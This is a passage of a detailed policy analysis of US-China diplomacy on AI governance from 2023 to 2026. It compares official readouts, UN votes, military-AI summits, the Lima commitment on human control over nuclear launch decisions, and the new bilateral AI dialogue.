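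The panel's members serve in their personal capacity and are to publish an annual report that synthesises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel has no power to regulate. Its task is close in principle to what the United States and China endorsed at Bletchley, where the signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks. But the UN runs the panel, and every member state can vote on who sits on it.

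### American opposition

The Biden administration had treated the UN as a useful place to set norms for AI. Vice President Harris wrote of the March 2024 resolution that "technology with global impact, such as AI, requires global action" (*Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*, 2024). In December 2024, a month before Biden left office, the United States convened a Security Council meeting on AI and international security, according to a UN transcript.

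The Trump administration took the opposite view when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly would usually have approved the list without a vote. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, and its representative registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted". She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

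The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Paraguay had sponsored the American resolution two years earlier, so it too had changed its position on the UN's role, or at least on this use of it. Ukraine abstained because it objected to an expert Russia had nominated. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

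The American argument about "overreach" has some merit as a point about institutions. A UN panel that reports every year can influence what governments accept as fact, and a government that expects to lead the industry may not want 192 others to have a say in that. The argument is weaker against this panel, which cannot regulate or stifle anything. The US representative seems to have worried more about what the UN might build on the panel than about its present powers.

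Her objection also fits a wider pattern of US objections to UN resolutions. On the day in August 2025 when the Assembly settled the panel's terms, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to United Nations records. Earlier in 2025 it had dissociated itself from an entire resolution partly because the text reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, according to another United Nations account. Neither text was about governing AI. The February vote is therefore better evidence of the Trump administration's view of the UN than of its view of the dangers of AI.

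The dispute over the 2030 Agenda is also relevant to the two 2024 resolutions on AI. Both reaffirm the Agenda in their opening lines, and the American one has sustainable development in its title. If the Trump administration applied the same standard to these resolutions, it could not support either one today, including the one the Biden administration wrote.

### China's position

Beijing has supported the UN's role throughout, partly because it finds the most allies there. At the February meeting, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had asked for a vote. China's representative urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". The UN's account of the speech does not mention loss of control or biological weapons, which are also within the panel's remit.

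This has been the consistent theme of Chinese diplomacy at the UN. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, told a meeting there in May 2025 that China would protect developing countries' right to develop and use AI "on an equal footing", according to *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance* (Zhang, 2025) in the state-run China Daily. China also set up a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal club of sympathetic governments. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, a speech to the group, Fu (2026) said that global governance of AI must keep pace with the technology.

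The United States and China disagreed over AI governance at the Security Council in September 2026. According to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian technology news site CNews, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Fu said that the opposing view would serve certain major powers that wanted to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

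In February the American representative had urged the UN to keep to its core missions, including peace and security. The United States also rejected global governance in the Security Council, which exists to maintain peace and security. It evidently objects to international control of AI in general, not only to the General Assembly as the venue.

### The vote of November 2026

In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, considered a Russian resolution supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua were co-authors. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with China in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). That report gives 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft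 after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 and says the United States and the European Union had both objected to the draft.

Much of the Russian text resembles the 2024 resolutions. It excludes military AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems and wider access for developing countries. CNews reported that it also stresses the importance of preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI, and that Western resistance centred on technology sharing and development support.

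The result is an unreliable measure of how much support the UN panel has lost. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union, had welcomed the panel in February, and this draft endorses it. European governments probably disliked something else in the text, or did not want to back a Russian initiative whose co-authors included North Korea. Washington may have had the same objections, although the Trump administration would have had reason to oppose the draft whoever had written it. China's vote is easier to interpret because it matches what Beijing had said about the UN since 2024.

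The committee has approved the draft, but the full Assembly is not due to consider it until December 2026. Some Russian outlets ran headlines wrongly saying that the UN had already adopted it.

### Did the 2024 consensus survive the change of government?

The two resolutions of 2024 remain in place. They created no legal duties, so Trump had nothing to withdraw from and could pursue a different policy without disowning them. Whether his administration would still accept their contents is a better test of US support than the fact that they remain in place.

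The US has reversed its position on the UN's role in AI, the point that had made it possible for Washington and Beijing to use the same forum. The Biden administration sponsored a resolution that gave the UN a modest part in AI capacity-building, and it let the Global Digital Compact pass with its plan for a panel and a dialogue. The Trump administration called both an overreach and voted against appointing the panel's members.

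Within about ten days of the panel vote, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which China also endorsed. Like the 2024 resolutions, the declaration favours wider access to AI, but no UN body is responsible for carrying it out. The Trump administration could apparently accept much of the 2024 language on access and trust, provided that the UN was not in charge.

The 2024 consensus never covered the severe risks in the Bletchley Declaration, so the partial collapse of that consensus is weak evidence about whether the two governments still agree on those risks. Neither resolution covers the dangers that Bessent proposed discussing with Beijing. Since September 2026, the two governments have planned to discuss such dangers in a bilateral dialogue.

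## Human control over nuclear weapons and military AI

The two UN resolutions that the United States and China co-sponsored in 2024 excluded military AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the most specific commitment on military AI that both governments have published, but it covers only that decision. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that Donald Trump and Xi had reached a much wider agreement. China is not publicly known to have confirmed his claim.

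### Three accounts of the Lima meeting

Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024. The American account is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts. The formal readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), was posted in English on the morning of 17 November, Beijing time. A spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed about three and a half hours later.

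| Subject | White House readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed" the need for human control | The same words, with "stressed" for "affirmed" | The same words, with "affirmed" |
| AI risks and safety | Address risks and "improve AI safety" | Absent | Deal with risks and "make AI safer" |
| Military AI in general | Consider the risks carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Consider the risks seriously and take "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
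| Cooperation and "AI for good" | Included | Included | Included |

Taken alone, the formal Chinese readout suggests that Beijing accepted little beyond the sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. The overview includes almost all of what is missing. It also lists the AI passages among the "common understandings achieved at the Lima meeting", which implies agreement more strongly than an account of what Xi told Biden would. The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" matters little, since the Foreign Ministry used both verbs for the same sentence on the same day.

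The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, but the connection is clear enough because both governments put it in a paragraph about AI. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the two presidents want human control "instead of AI" over the decision. Taken literally, the official wording is a little broader, because it would also rule out a launch by a simple automatic device without AI. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed its leaders.

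The Lima sentence is stronger on shared wording than on obligation. The presidents affirmed a "need", which is a statement of principle, and neither explicitly promised that his own country would keep a person in charge. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, nevertheless described the sentence to reporters as an agreement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

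### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima sentence requires human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one step in a longer process. Before that decision, satellites and radars look for an attack, software and analysts judge whether a signal is real, and officers draw up options for the leader. Afterward, the order travels to the crews who launch the missiles.

Stanislav Petrov's response to a false alarm shows why the earlier steps matter. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported to his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably detected sunlight on clouds rather than missile exhaust. Petrov had no power to launch weapons. His job was to assess a warning, and a government could give that job to an AI system without breaking the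 Lima sentence.

The same is true of advice on targets. Suppose an AI system detects an attack, estimates its size, recommends one of four responses and gives the president eight minutes to choose. The president formally controls the decision, but in eight minutes he has no independent way to check the warning or work out a fifth response. People also tend to trust automated recommendations too much, especially under pressure, which psychologists call automation bias. The president's actual control depends on parts of the process that Biden and Xi did not mention.

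The United States had already made a broader commitment. In 2022 it joined Britain and France in committing to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warning and advice that precede the decision, and "executing" covers the launch order. The commitment doesn't ban AI from either stage, but it requires people to take part. China did not agree to the words "informing" or "executing" in Lima.

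The Lima statement also does not specifically address conventional weapons. An AI-controlled attack with ordinary missiles on a nuclear command centre could start a nuclear crisis, and so could a group of underwater drones that followed a missile submarine too closely. Only the statement's general sentence about prudence applies to such cases, and it is imprecise, since any government would describe its own military programmes as prudent and responsible.

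The presidents also did not agree on any way for each country to verify what the other is doing. Verification would be hard in any case, because satellite images can show missile silos but not the software an early-warning centre runs, and neither country is likely to let the other's engineers inspect it. The two governments did not even agree to describe their own procedures to each other, and outsiders have no evidence with which to judge whether either is keeping its word.

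The commitment to human control over nuclear weapons is easy to keep. When asked whether there was an imminent threat, Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. If he was right, neither military had to change anything to comply, and the fact that no machine has launched a nuclear weapon since then is not evidence that the commitment worked. Sullivan defended it because he saw a "long-term strategic risk" in two nuclear powers with advanced AI "not being able to reach a meeting of the minds on basically anything". He said that you need to start somewhere and that the proposition was straightforward.

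### How Washington got it

The United States had already been seeking such a commitment. In February 2023 it included the broader formula on nuclear weapons in a draft political declaration on military AI, which it invited other countries to join. It dropped the nuclear passage from the final version that November, but China still did not join. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same promise as the United States, Britain and France.

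China initially held back from an agreement with the United States on AI and nuclear weapons. Some press reports had predicted that Biden and Xi would reach one at Woodside, California, in November 2023, but they did not. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse the document from a summit on military AI in Seoul, which contained the broader wording on human control. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reported that the agreement in Lima followed "months of reported resistance".

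When a reporter asked how Beijing's position had changed since Seoul, Sullivan said to ask the Chinese, and added, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had made this statement for the first time.

Neither government has explained the change, but there are a few likely reasons. The Lima sentence was much shorter than the Seoul document, and Beijing could accept it without joining a Western-led process. It also did not commit China to talks about the size of its nuclear arsenal, which is far smaller than the American one and which Beijing has long refused to negotiate over. Sullivan said that arms control is about how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, while nuclear risk reduction is about avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He did not predict any further steps.

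The timing may also have helped, because a modest agreement on an uncontroversial principle suited both leaders. Biden had two months left in office, and Xi used the meeting to draw lessons from the past four years of US-China relations and to address the next administration.

### After Biden

Asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would keep the commitment, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not." Neither the Trump administration nor China is known to have repudiated the commitment. That is weak evidence that either government still supports it, since leaving an old statement in place requires no action.

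Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin had a better opportunity to reaffirm it on 19 November 2026, when they issued their declaration on nuclear war in Shenzhen. The three countries hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, and Russia had not been part of the Lima agreement. They could have repeated the Lima sentence, but the declaration does not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they promised dialogue on nuclear risks without a timetable, and that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

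The omission is weak evidence that anyone has gone back on the Lima agreement. The declaration is short and may have been settled in a hurry, and it may have been Moscow that wanted AI left out. Still, two years after Lima, the same Chinese leader and a new American president left the sentence out of a text on nuclear danger.

### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

The day after that declaration, Bessent gave CNBC his account of what Trump and Xi had agreed. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes" and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he rephrased this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

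"Any military decisions" covers everything an armed force does with AI, even choosing a supply truck's route, while "major military actions" covers only large actions, and nobody has said what counts as "major". Four invented cases compare the two versions with each other and with the sentence from Lima.

| Case | A human in "any military decisions" | No autonomy in "major military actions" | Lima sentence |
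|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down an incoming missile by itself | Not allowed | Allowed | Does not apply |
| A drone loses its radio link and picks its own target | Not allowed | Probably allowed | Does not apply |
| An AI system orders the opening strikes of an air war | Not allowed | Not allowed | Does not apply |
| An AI system orders a nuclear launch | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

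The top row fits the broad version least well. Both navies already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would often be too slow. If Trump and Xi had agreed to put a human into every such decision, they would have promised to switch off a defence their ships rely on. That seems very unlikely, so the narrower version is probably closer to what they discussed.

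The second row matters more for future wars. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, and the obvious remedy is to let the drone finish the attack alone. Under the narrow version, a country could send out thousands of such drones, one small action at a time, as long as a person had approved the operation as a whole. Bessent's third wording also seems to allow this, since it requires a human only at the launch of the operation and sets no rule for what the machines do afterward.

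"Involved" is also a weak word. A sailor who sets a gun to automatic in the morning is, in some sense, involved in every shot it fires that day, and a general who approves a list of 200 targets after a minute's glance is involved in every strike on them. Diplomats who work on autonomous weapons have argued for years over whether to require human control, human judgment or human involvement, and involvement requires the least of the person.

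Reuters and Bloomberg led their reports on the interview with different versions of the agreement. The Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times, led with an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Bloomberg report, carried by Mint as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, led with the narrower claim about autonomous "major military actions". Both reports quoted the same sentence, but readers of the Reuters report would think the two presidents had agreed to a much broader rule than readers of the Bloomberg report would.

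Bessent may have been speaking loosely on television. He leads the administration's relations with China, but as Treasury secretary he would not write the rules for American forces. According to The Straits Times, he also said the agreement required "other safeguards" besides human involvement, but he did not name any. He presented the understanding as separate from the race for AI supremacy, which he expected to continue.

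### The search for a second source

The three official accounts of the Lima meeting match on the sentence about nuclear weapons. Neither government has published a text that supports Bessent's claim. The closest Chinese statement is Xi's general call in Shenzhen for AI that "always remains under human control", and Global Times did not report Trump's reply to it.

The phrase "always" under human control could fairly be read to cover AI in weapons, which would go even further than Bessent's narrow version. But Chinese officials have mentioned the military explicitly before, and the spokesperson's overview from Lima had a separate clause on AI "for the military domain". If Xi had accepted a new limit on his armed forces in Shenzhen, his officials could have included it in a similar clause.

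American accounts don't clarify much either. Trump announced "joint guardrails" that same day, giving as his reason that super intelligence "may be too super", KJZZ reported. Bessent was describing something already agreed, but Trump's guardrails were still to come. Both accounts could be true if the understanding on military decisions was meant as the start of the guardrails, but neither man made that connection.

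Trump and Xi have both used the word "guardrails," but with different meanings, so the shared word does not establish an agreement. Trump uses it for limits on a technology. In the Chinese readout from Lima, Xi named Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system and its right to develop as red lines that the United States must not cross, and called these "the most important guardrails and safety nets" of the relationship.

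Before the trip, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was talking about the technology in general, and also mentioned testing models before release. Human oversight was therefore on the American agenda for Shenzhen, which makes it more believable that the presidents discussed it. The claim may have grown out of a more general exchange, in which Xi called for human control over AI and Trump agreed, and which Bessent then applied to war.

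The evidence fits that account about as well as it fits a private agreement on military AI. A White House fact sheet containing the commitment would make Bessent's version much stronger, and a matching Chinese sentence would make it as well supported as the Lima agreement. Without them, the claim fails the test of shared wording, and how precise it is depends on which half of one sentence a reader relies on.

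### Three summits on military AI

Governments have tried to agree on broader rules at a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, and officials, soldiers, companies and researchers attend. The summits' documents are voluntary.

The first summit on military AI took place in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its "call to action". They agreed that armed forces should use AI responsibly and in line with international law, and that humans should oversee it. This was the first text on AI risk that both governments endorsed from 2023 onward, though military AI later became the subject they found hardest. The call to action was short and general, and it prohibited nothing.

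South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 governments again endorsed the resulting document, a more detailed "blueprint for action". The United States was among them, but China was not, although it had sent a representative. The blueprint included the broad formula on nuclear weapons, which calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on their use. Two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence, which includes human control but not the rest of the formula.

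The words "informing and executing" may have kept China from endorsing the Seoul text, but the blueprint covered many other subjects, and China gave no detailed public reason that would single out the nuclear passage. The comparison shows only that Beijing accepted a narrow commitment with Washington soon after declining a broader one in a larger group.

Neither country endorsed the final document of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 governments present did. The document's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. The American position had changed since the Biden administration, which backed the two earlier texts. The United States also voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI in February.

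Both governments endorsed the first summit's document, split over the second's in Seoul, and declined to endorse the third's in Spain. They had different reasons for staying out in Spain. The Trump administration distrusts international rules that might slow American development. Since Seoul, China has kept its distance from a process that American allies lead, though it still calls for human control over weapons in its own statements and at the UN.

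### What China means by an unacceptable autonomous weapon

China has supported some kind of ban on autonomous weapons since 2018, which surprises people who know only that it declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint. The catch is in the definition. Negotiations on these weapons take place mainly in Geneva, in a group of experts set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In a working paper that it gave the group in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and listed five basic features of the unacceptable kind:

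- lethality, meaning that the weapon carries enough force to kill
- full autonomy, with no human intervention or control during the whole of the task
- no way for anyone to stop it once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, so that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets
- evolution, so that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected

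A weapon would apparently need all five features to meet the definition, and almost none does. A machine that nobody can recall, that attacks regardless of the target and that changes in ways its makers did not foresee would endanger the army that deployed it, so no commander would want one. A weapon that kills regardless of its target also already breaks the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

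The definition leaves out weapons that armies want. A drone that searches an area for tanks, chooses one and destroys it without further instruction lacks at least two of the five features if it can tell a tank from a bus and its operator can call it back. This holds even if the operator had no time to call it back or the radio link was down. China would consider such a drone acceptable if it stayed under human control, a commander could suspend it at any time, and it complied with the laws of war.

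The Chinese approach has some merit. The countries with the strongest armed forces are unlikely to give up weapons that already work, and a narrow ban that they all joined might do more good than a broad one that they ignored. The conditions on acceptable systems are also worth having. A rule that a commander must always be able to suspend a weapon would affect real designs if governments enforced it, and it is close to what campaigners want. But China proposed banning only the unacceptable weapons, and in 2018 it made clear that the ban would cover their use and not their development. A country could therefore build nearly any autonomous weapon now in prospect and still support the Chinese position.

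The American government reaches a similar position through different arguments. It has resisted a new treaty in Geneva, arguing that the existing laws of war already apply. For conventional weapons, it also prefers the term "human judgment" to "human control", because it argues that people can exercise judgment when they design, test and deploy a weapon, without supervising each shot. Bessent used the American term, "human judgment", in his speech of 10 November, and Xi used the Chinese one, "human control", in Shenzhen. That may be a coincidence, since Bessent is not a weapons negotiator.

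In 2019 the United States, China and the other members of the convention in Geneva endorsed 11 guiding principles by consensus. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principle does not settle how much of the decision a machine may make. For example, a commander who sends out a fully autonomous drone can be held responsible for the result even if he had no influence over which vehicle it hit.

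Even if Xi did agree, as Bessent claims, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous" for major military actions, the two governments might interpret "autonomous" differently. An American official might apply the word to any system that selects and attacks targets without further human input. A Chinese official who used the 2022 paper's definition might apply it only to a system with no human control at any point and no off switch. A drone that selected and attacked targets on its own but could be switched off would then violate the agreement under the American reading but not the Chinese one.

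### How the two governments voted at the UN

The United States and China voted differently on the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to autonomous weapons, in December 2023. The United States voted for it and China abstained. The resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and Russia and India were among the four against. It stressed the urgent need to address the concerns these weapons raise and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

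China abstained even though it supports a ban. The resolution did not use China's definition of autonomous weapons, and it opened the subject to the whole Assembly, where a broader view of these weapons was likely to prevail. Beijing has preferred to keep the question in Geneva, where decisions require consensus and any government, including China's, can block a result.

In December 2024 the United States and China both voted for a UN resolution on AI in the military domain. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started the REAIM summits, drafted the resolution, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI and again asked for governments' views. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed and 5 abstentions. China had declined to endorse the same sponsors' blueprint in Seoul three months earlier, but judging by its vote, it evidently did not object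 to discussing military AI with them. The UN resolution was milder than the blueprint, and Beijing has more influence at the UN than at a summit hosted by American allies.

This was the most that Washington and Beijing managed on military AI in the Assembly, and it came within six weeks of Lima and a month before Biden left office. A year later, in December 2025, the Assembly passed another resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The American vote had changed from yes to no in two years, while China had abstained both times.

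The same month, the Assembly voted on the subject Biden and Xi had discussed. The resolution addressed the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which are the sensors, networks and procedures that carry warnings to leaders and orders to crews. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control until they give up their nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, but China did not.

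In 2022, the United States promised to keep humans involved in the actions that inform and execute a nuclear decision, and it spent two years asking China to say something similar. With Trump in office, it voted against the General Assembly resolution, which contained much the same idea. The vote did not strictly contradict the Lima sentence, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the resolution dealt with everything around that decision. Washington also routinely opposes UN texts that call for nuclear disarmament, as this one did in passing.

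## Direct talks and leaders' meetings on AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have held two known rounds of formal talks on AI since 2023, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also raised the subject at several meetings. None of these conversations is known to have produced a joint text on AI, so outsiders have to compare the two governments' separate accounts. Both governments usually report that they will keep talking, but they describe the purpose of the talks differently.

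### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after their governments had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through talks between the two governments. The Chinese account also confirmed that the talks would happen, listing them alongside military communication and the fight against illegal drugs, but it did not state their purpose.

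Both leaders also raised a dispute over technology that has continued alongside the AI talks. Biden said he would keep stopping others from using advanced American technology against the United States. Xi objected to American export controls and investment screening, which he saw as an attempt to contain China.

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva for a day on 14 May 2024, after six months of arrangements. The American team came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a senior Foreign Ministry diplomat led the Chinese team. Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that US technology controls were not up for negotiation.

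Afterwards, both governments called the exchange constructive and said they had discussed the risks of AI. The White House added that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing added that it had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. Neither government reported the other's complaint or announced a date for another round.

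### Two years without a second round

The next formal round came 28 months later. Trump's return to office can't explain the whole gap, because Biden had eight more months as president after Geneva. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, discussed next steps on AI safety with Wang Yi in Beijing in August 2024, and Biden and Xi agreed on their sentence about nuclear weapons in Lima that November. But the officials who had met for one day in Geneva are not known to have held a second round before Biden left office. The most specific commitment of the Biden years therefore came from a leaders' meeting rather than from the AI talks the leaders had set up.

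Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to the Chinese account, Xi listed AI as a possible area of cooperation, along with telecoms fraud and illegal immigration. Trump spoke to reporters mainly about tariffs, soybeans, fentanyl and rare earths. Neither government announced any talks on AI.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. China's first account of the results was the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), dated 15 May. In his answers to seven questions, Wang listed the fields in which the presidents wanted more exchanges, from military relations and trade to agriculture and tourism, but did not mention AI.

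Four days later, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the two leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between the governments, according to Xinhua. He was replying to a question, but Chinese ministries often make prepared announcements that way, so the format is weak evidence of how important Beijing thought the dialogue was. Wang's silence is more informative, because it means that either the two sides had not settled the matter by the time Trump left or Beijing considered it less important than tourism.

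The two governments also described the planned dialogue differently. Bessent named a specific danger that month, the spread of powerful models to non-state actors, while Guo did not name any.

### New York, September 2026: AI joins the trade talks

The dialogue began as an addition to tariff negotiations. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade talks, met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, covers the AI talks in a single sentence at the end and does not include what anyone said.

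On 24 September, the day Trump and Xi met in Washington, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries' delegations had already held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva two years earlier. According to a report from the state broadcaster CCTV, carried by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, He and Bessent spoke in New York as the lead officials for their countries.

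The spokesman claimed "multiple points of consensus" after listing trade issues, such as tariff cuts and a longer truce. On AI, he said only that the dialogue had taken place.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported that the meeting had achieved more. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), He and Bessent's teams discussed the potential risks and public benefits of AI, and agreed to set up a dedicated channel for major incidents and to meet again before the end of the year. The article does not name a source. If it is right, the trade negotiators had settled almost everything on AI that Trump and Xi announced at the end of that week. The official texts are consistent with the report, since both refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one.

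The choice of negotiators has advantages. Bessent and He had already met many times, this was the eighth round of trade consultations, and both have direct access to their presidents. The Geneva delegations had less authority and no regular reason to meet again. But neither Bessent's nor He's department specialises in testing AI models, and officials who negotiate over tariffs and AI on the same day may be tempted to trade a concession on one for a concession on the other.

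### Washington, 23 to 25 September

Trump and Xi spoke for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office on 24 September. According to the Chinese readout quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026), Xi said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" in AI. He proposed that they continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of the technology. He also said that AI must stay under human control.

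In the Chinese readout, Trump replied that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had not published its own readout by the following morning, so the only official record of Trump's words was Chinese. The wording is probably not exactly his, because he had been insisting on the name "super intelligence" for weeks and the readout uses "AI".

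His own statements that week were much less enthusiastic. Two days before the meeting, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. On the morning of the talks, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. CBS News reported that on Saturday he told reporters the United States was well ahead and he was "not looking to open it up".

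Trump and the Chinese government each gave a doubtful account of the other's position. Trump said Xi wanted to leave AI exactly where it is, but Xi had asked for joint action against misuse. The Chinese government said Trump favoured cooperation on AI. He may well have told Xi so, but he told American reporters that he would "rather not integrate".

### Two lists of results

The lists of agreed outcomes are better evidence than either government's account of the conversation, because each government presented its list as what both sides had accepted. The White House published its list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, Washington time. About seven hours later, China's Foreign Ministry posted the English version of its list, which has eight "deliverables and understandings". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to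 establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI.

| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" |
| Status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue |
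| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same words, with "AI" |
| Term for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Absent |

The first five rows are so similar that officials almost certainly compared drafts, and the nearly identical sentences on AI probably reflect wording that both sides had settled. Beijing published second and could have adapted the American text, but it did not simply copy it, because the two governments kept different wording on Iran. The White House said the leaders agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while China's list has them agreeing that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one.

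The two governments agreed on procedure. They will discuss risks and benefits and have a channel for incidents. Neither list includes a specific risk, such as the loss of control over an AI system or its use in cyberattacks, although Bessent had proposed both as subjects for the talks. An outsider could easily check only the date, and even that depends on the wording, since "by November" would allow an October meeting and "in November" would not.

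The two accounts differ most clearly on the name, but they also differ on misuse. In the readout of 24 September, joint prevention of misuse was Xi's proposal, and it was missing from China's list two days later. Wang Yi then told the press that the two leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The American passage that The Korea Times quotes contains no similar commitment.

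The safer reading is that Xi proposed this and Wang later described it as agreed, because Beijing left it out of its list of agreed results. Trump may still have accepted it at the meeting. The White House had similarly described Trump's preferred name as agreed.

The government raising "misuse" has also changed since Geneva, where the Americans raised it as a complaint about China's conduct. A shared promise to prevent misuse would therefore be less simple than it sounds, unless the governments first agreed on whose uses count as misuse.

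### The dispute over the name

Trump objects to the word "artificial" because, he told reporters, "it means it's fake, and it's not fake". The Korea Times reported that he wants all American documents to use "super intelligence" instead. According to the White House fact sheet, the two leaders agreed on the term.

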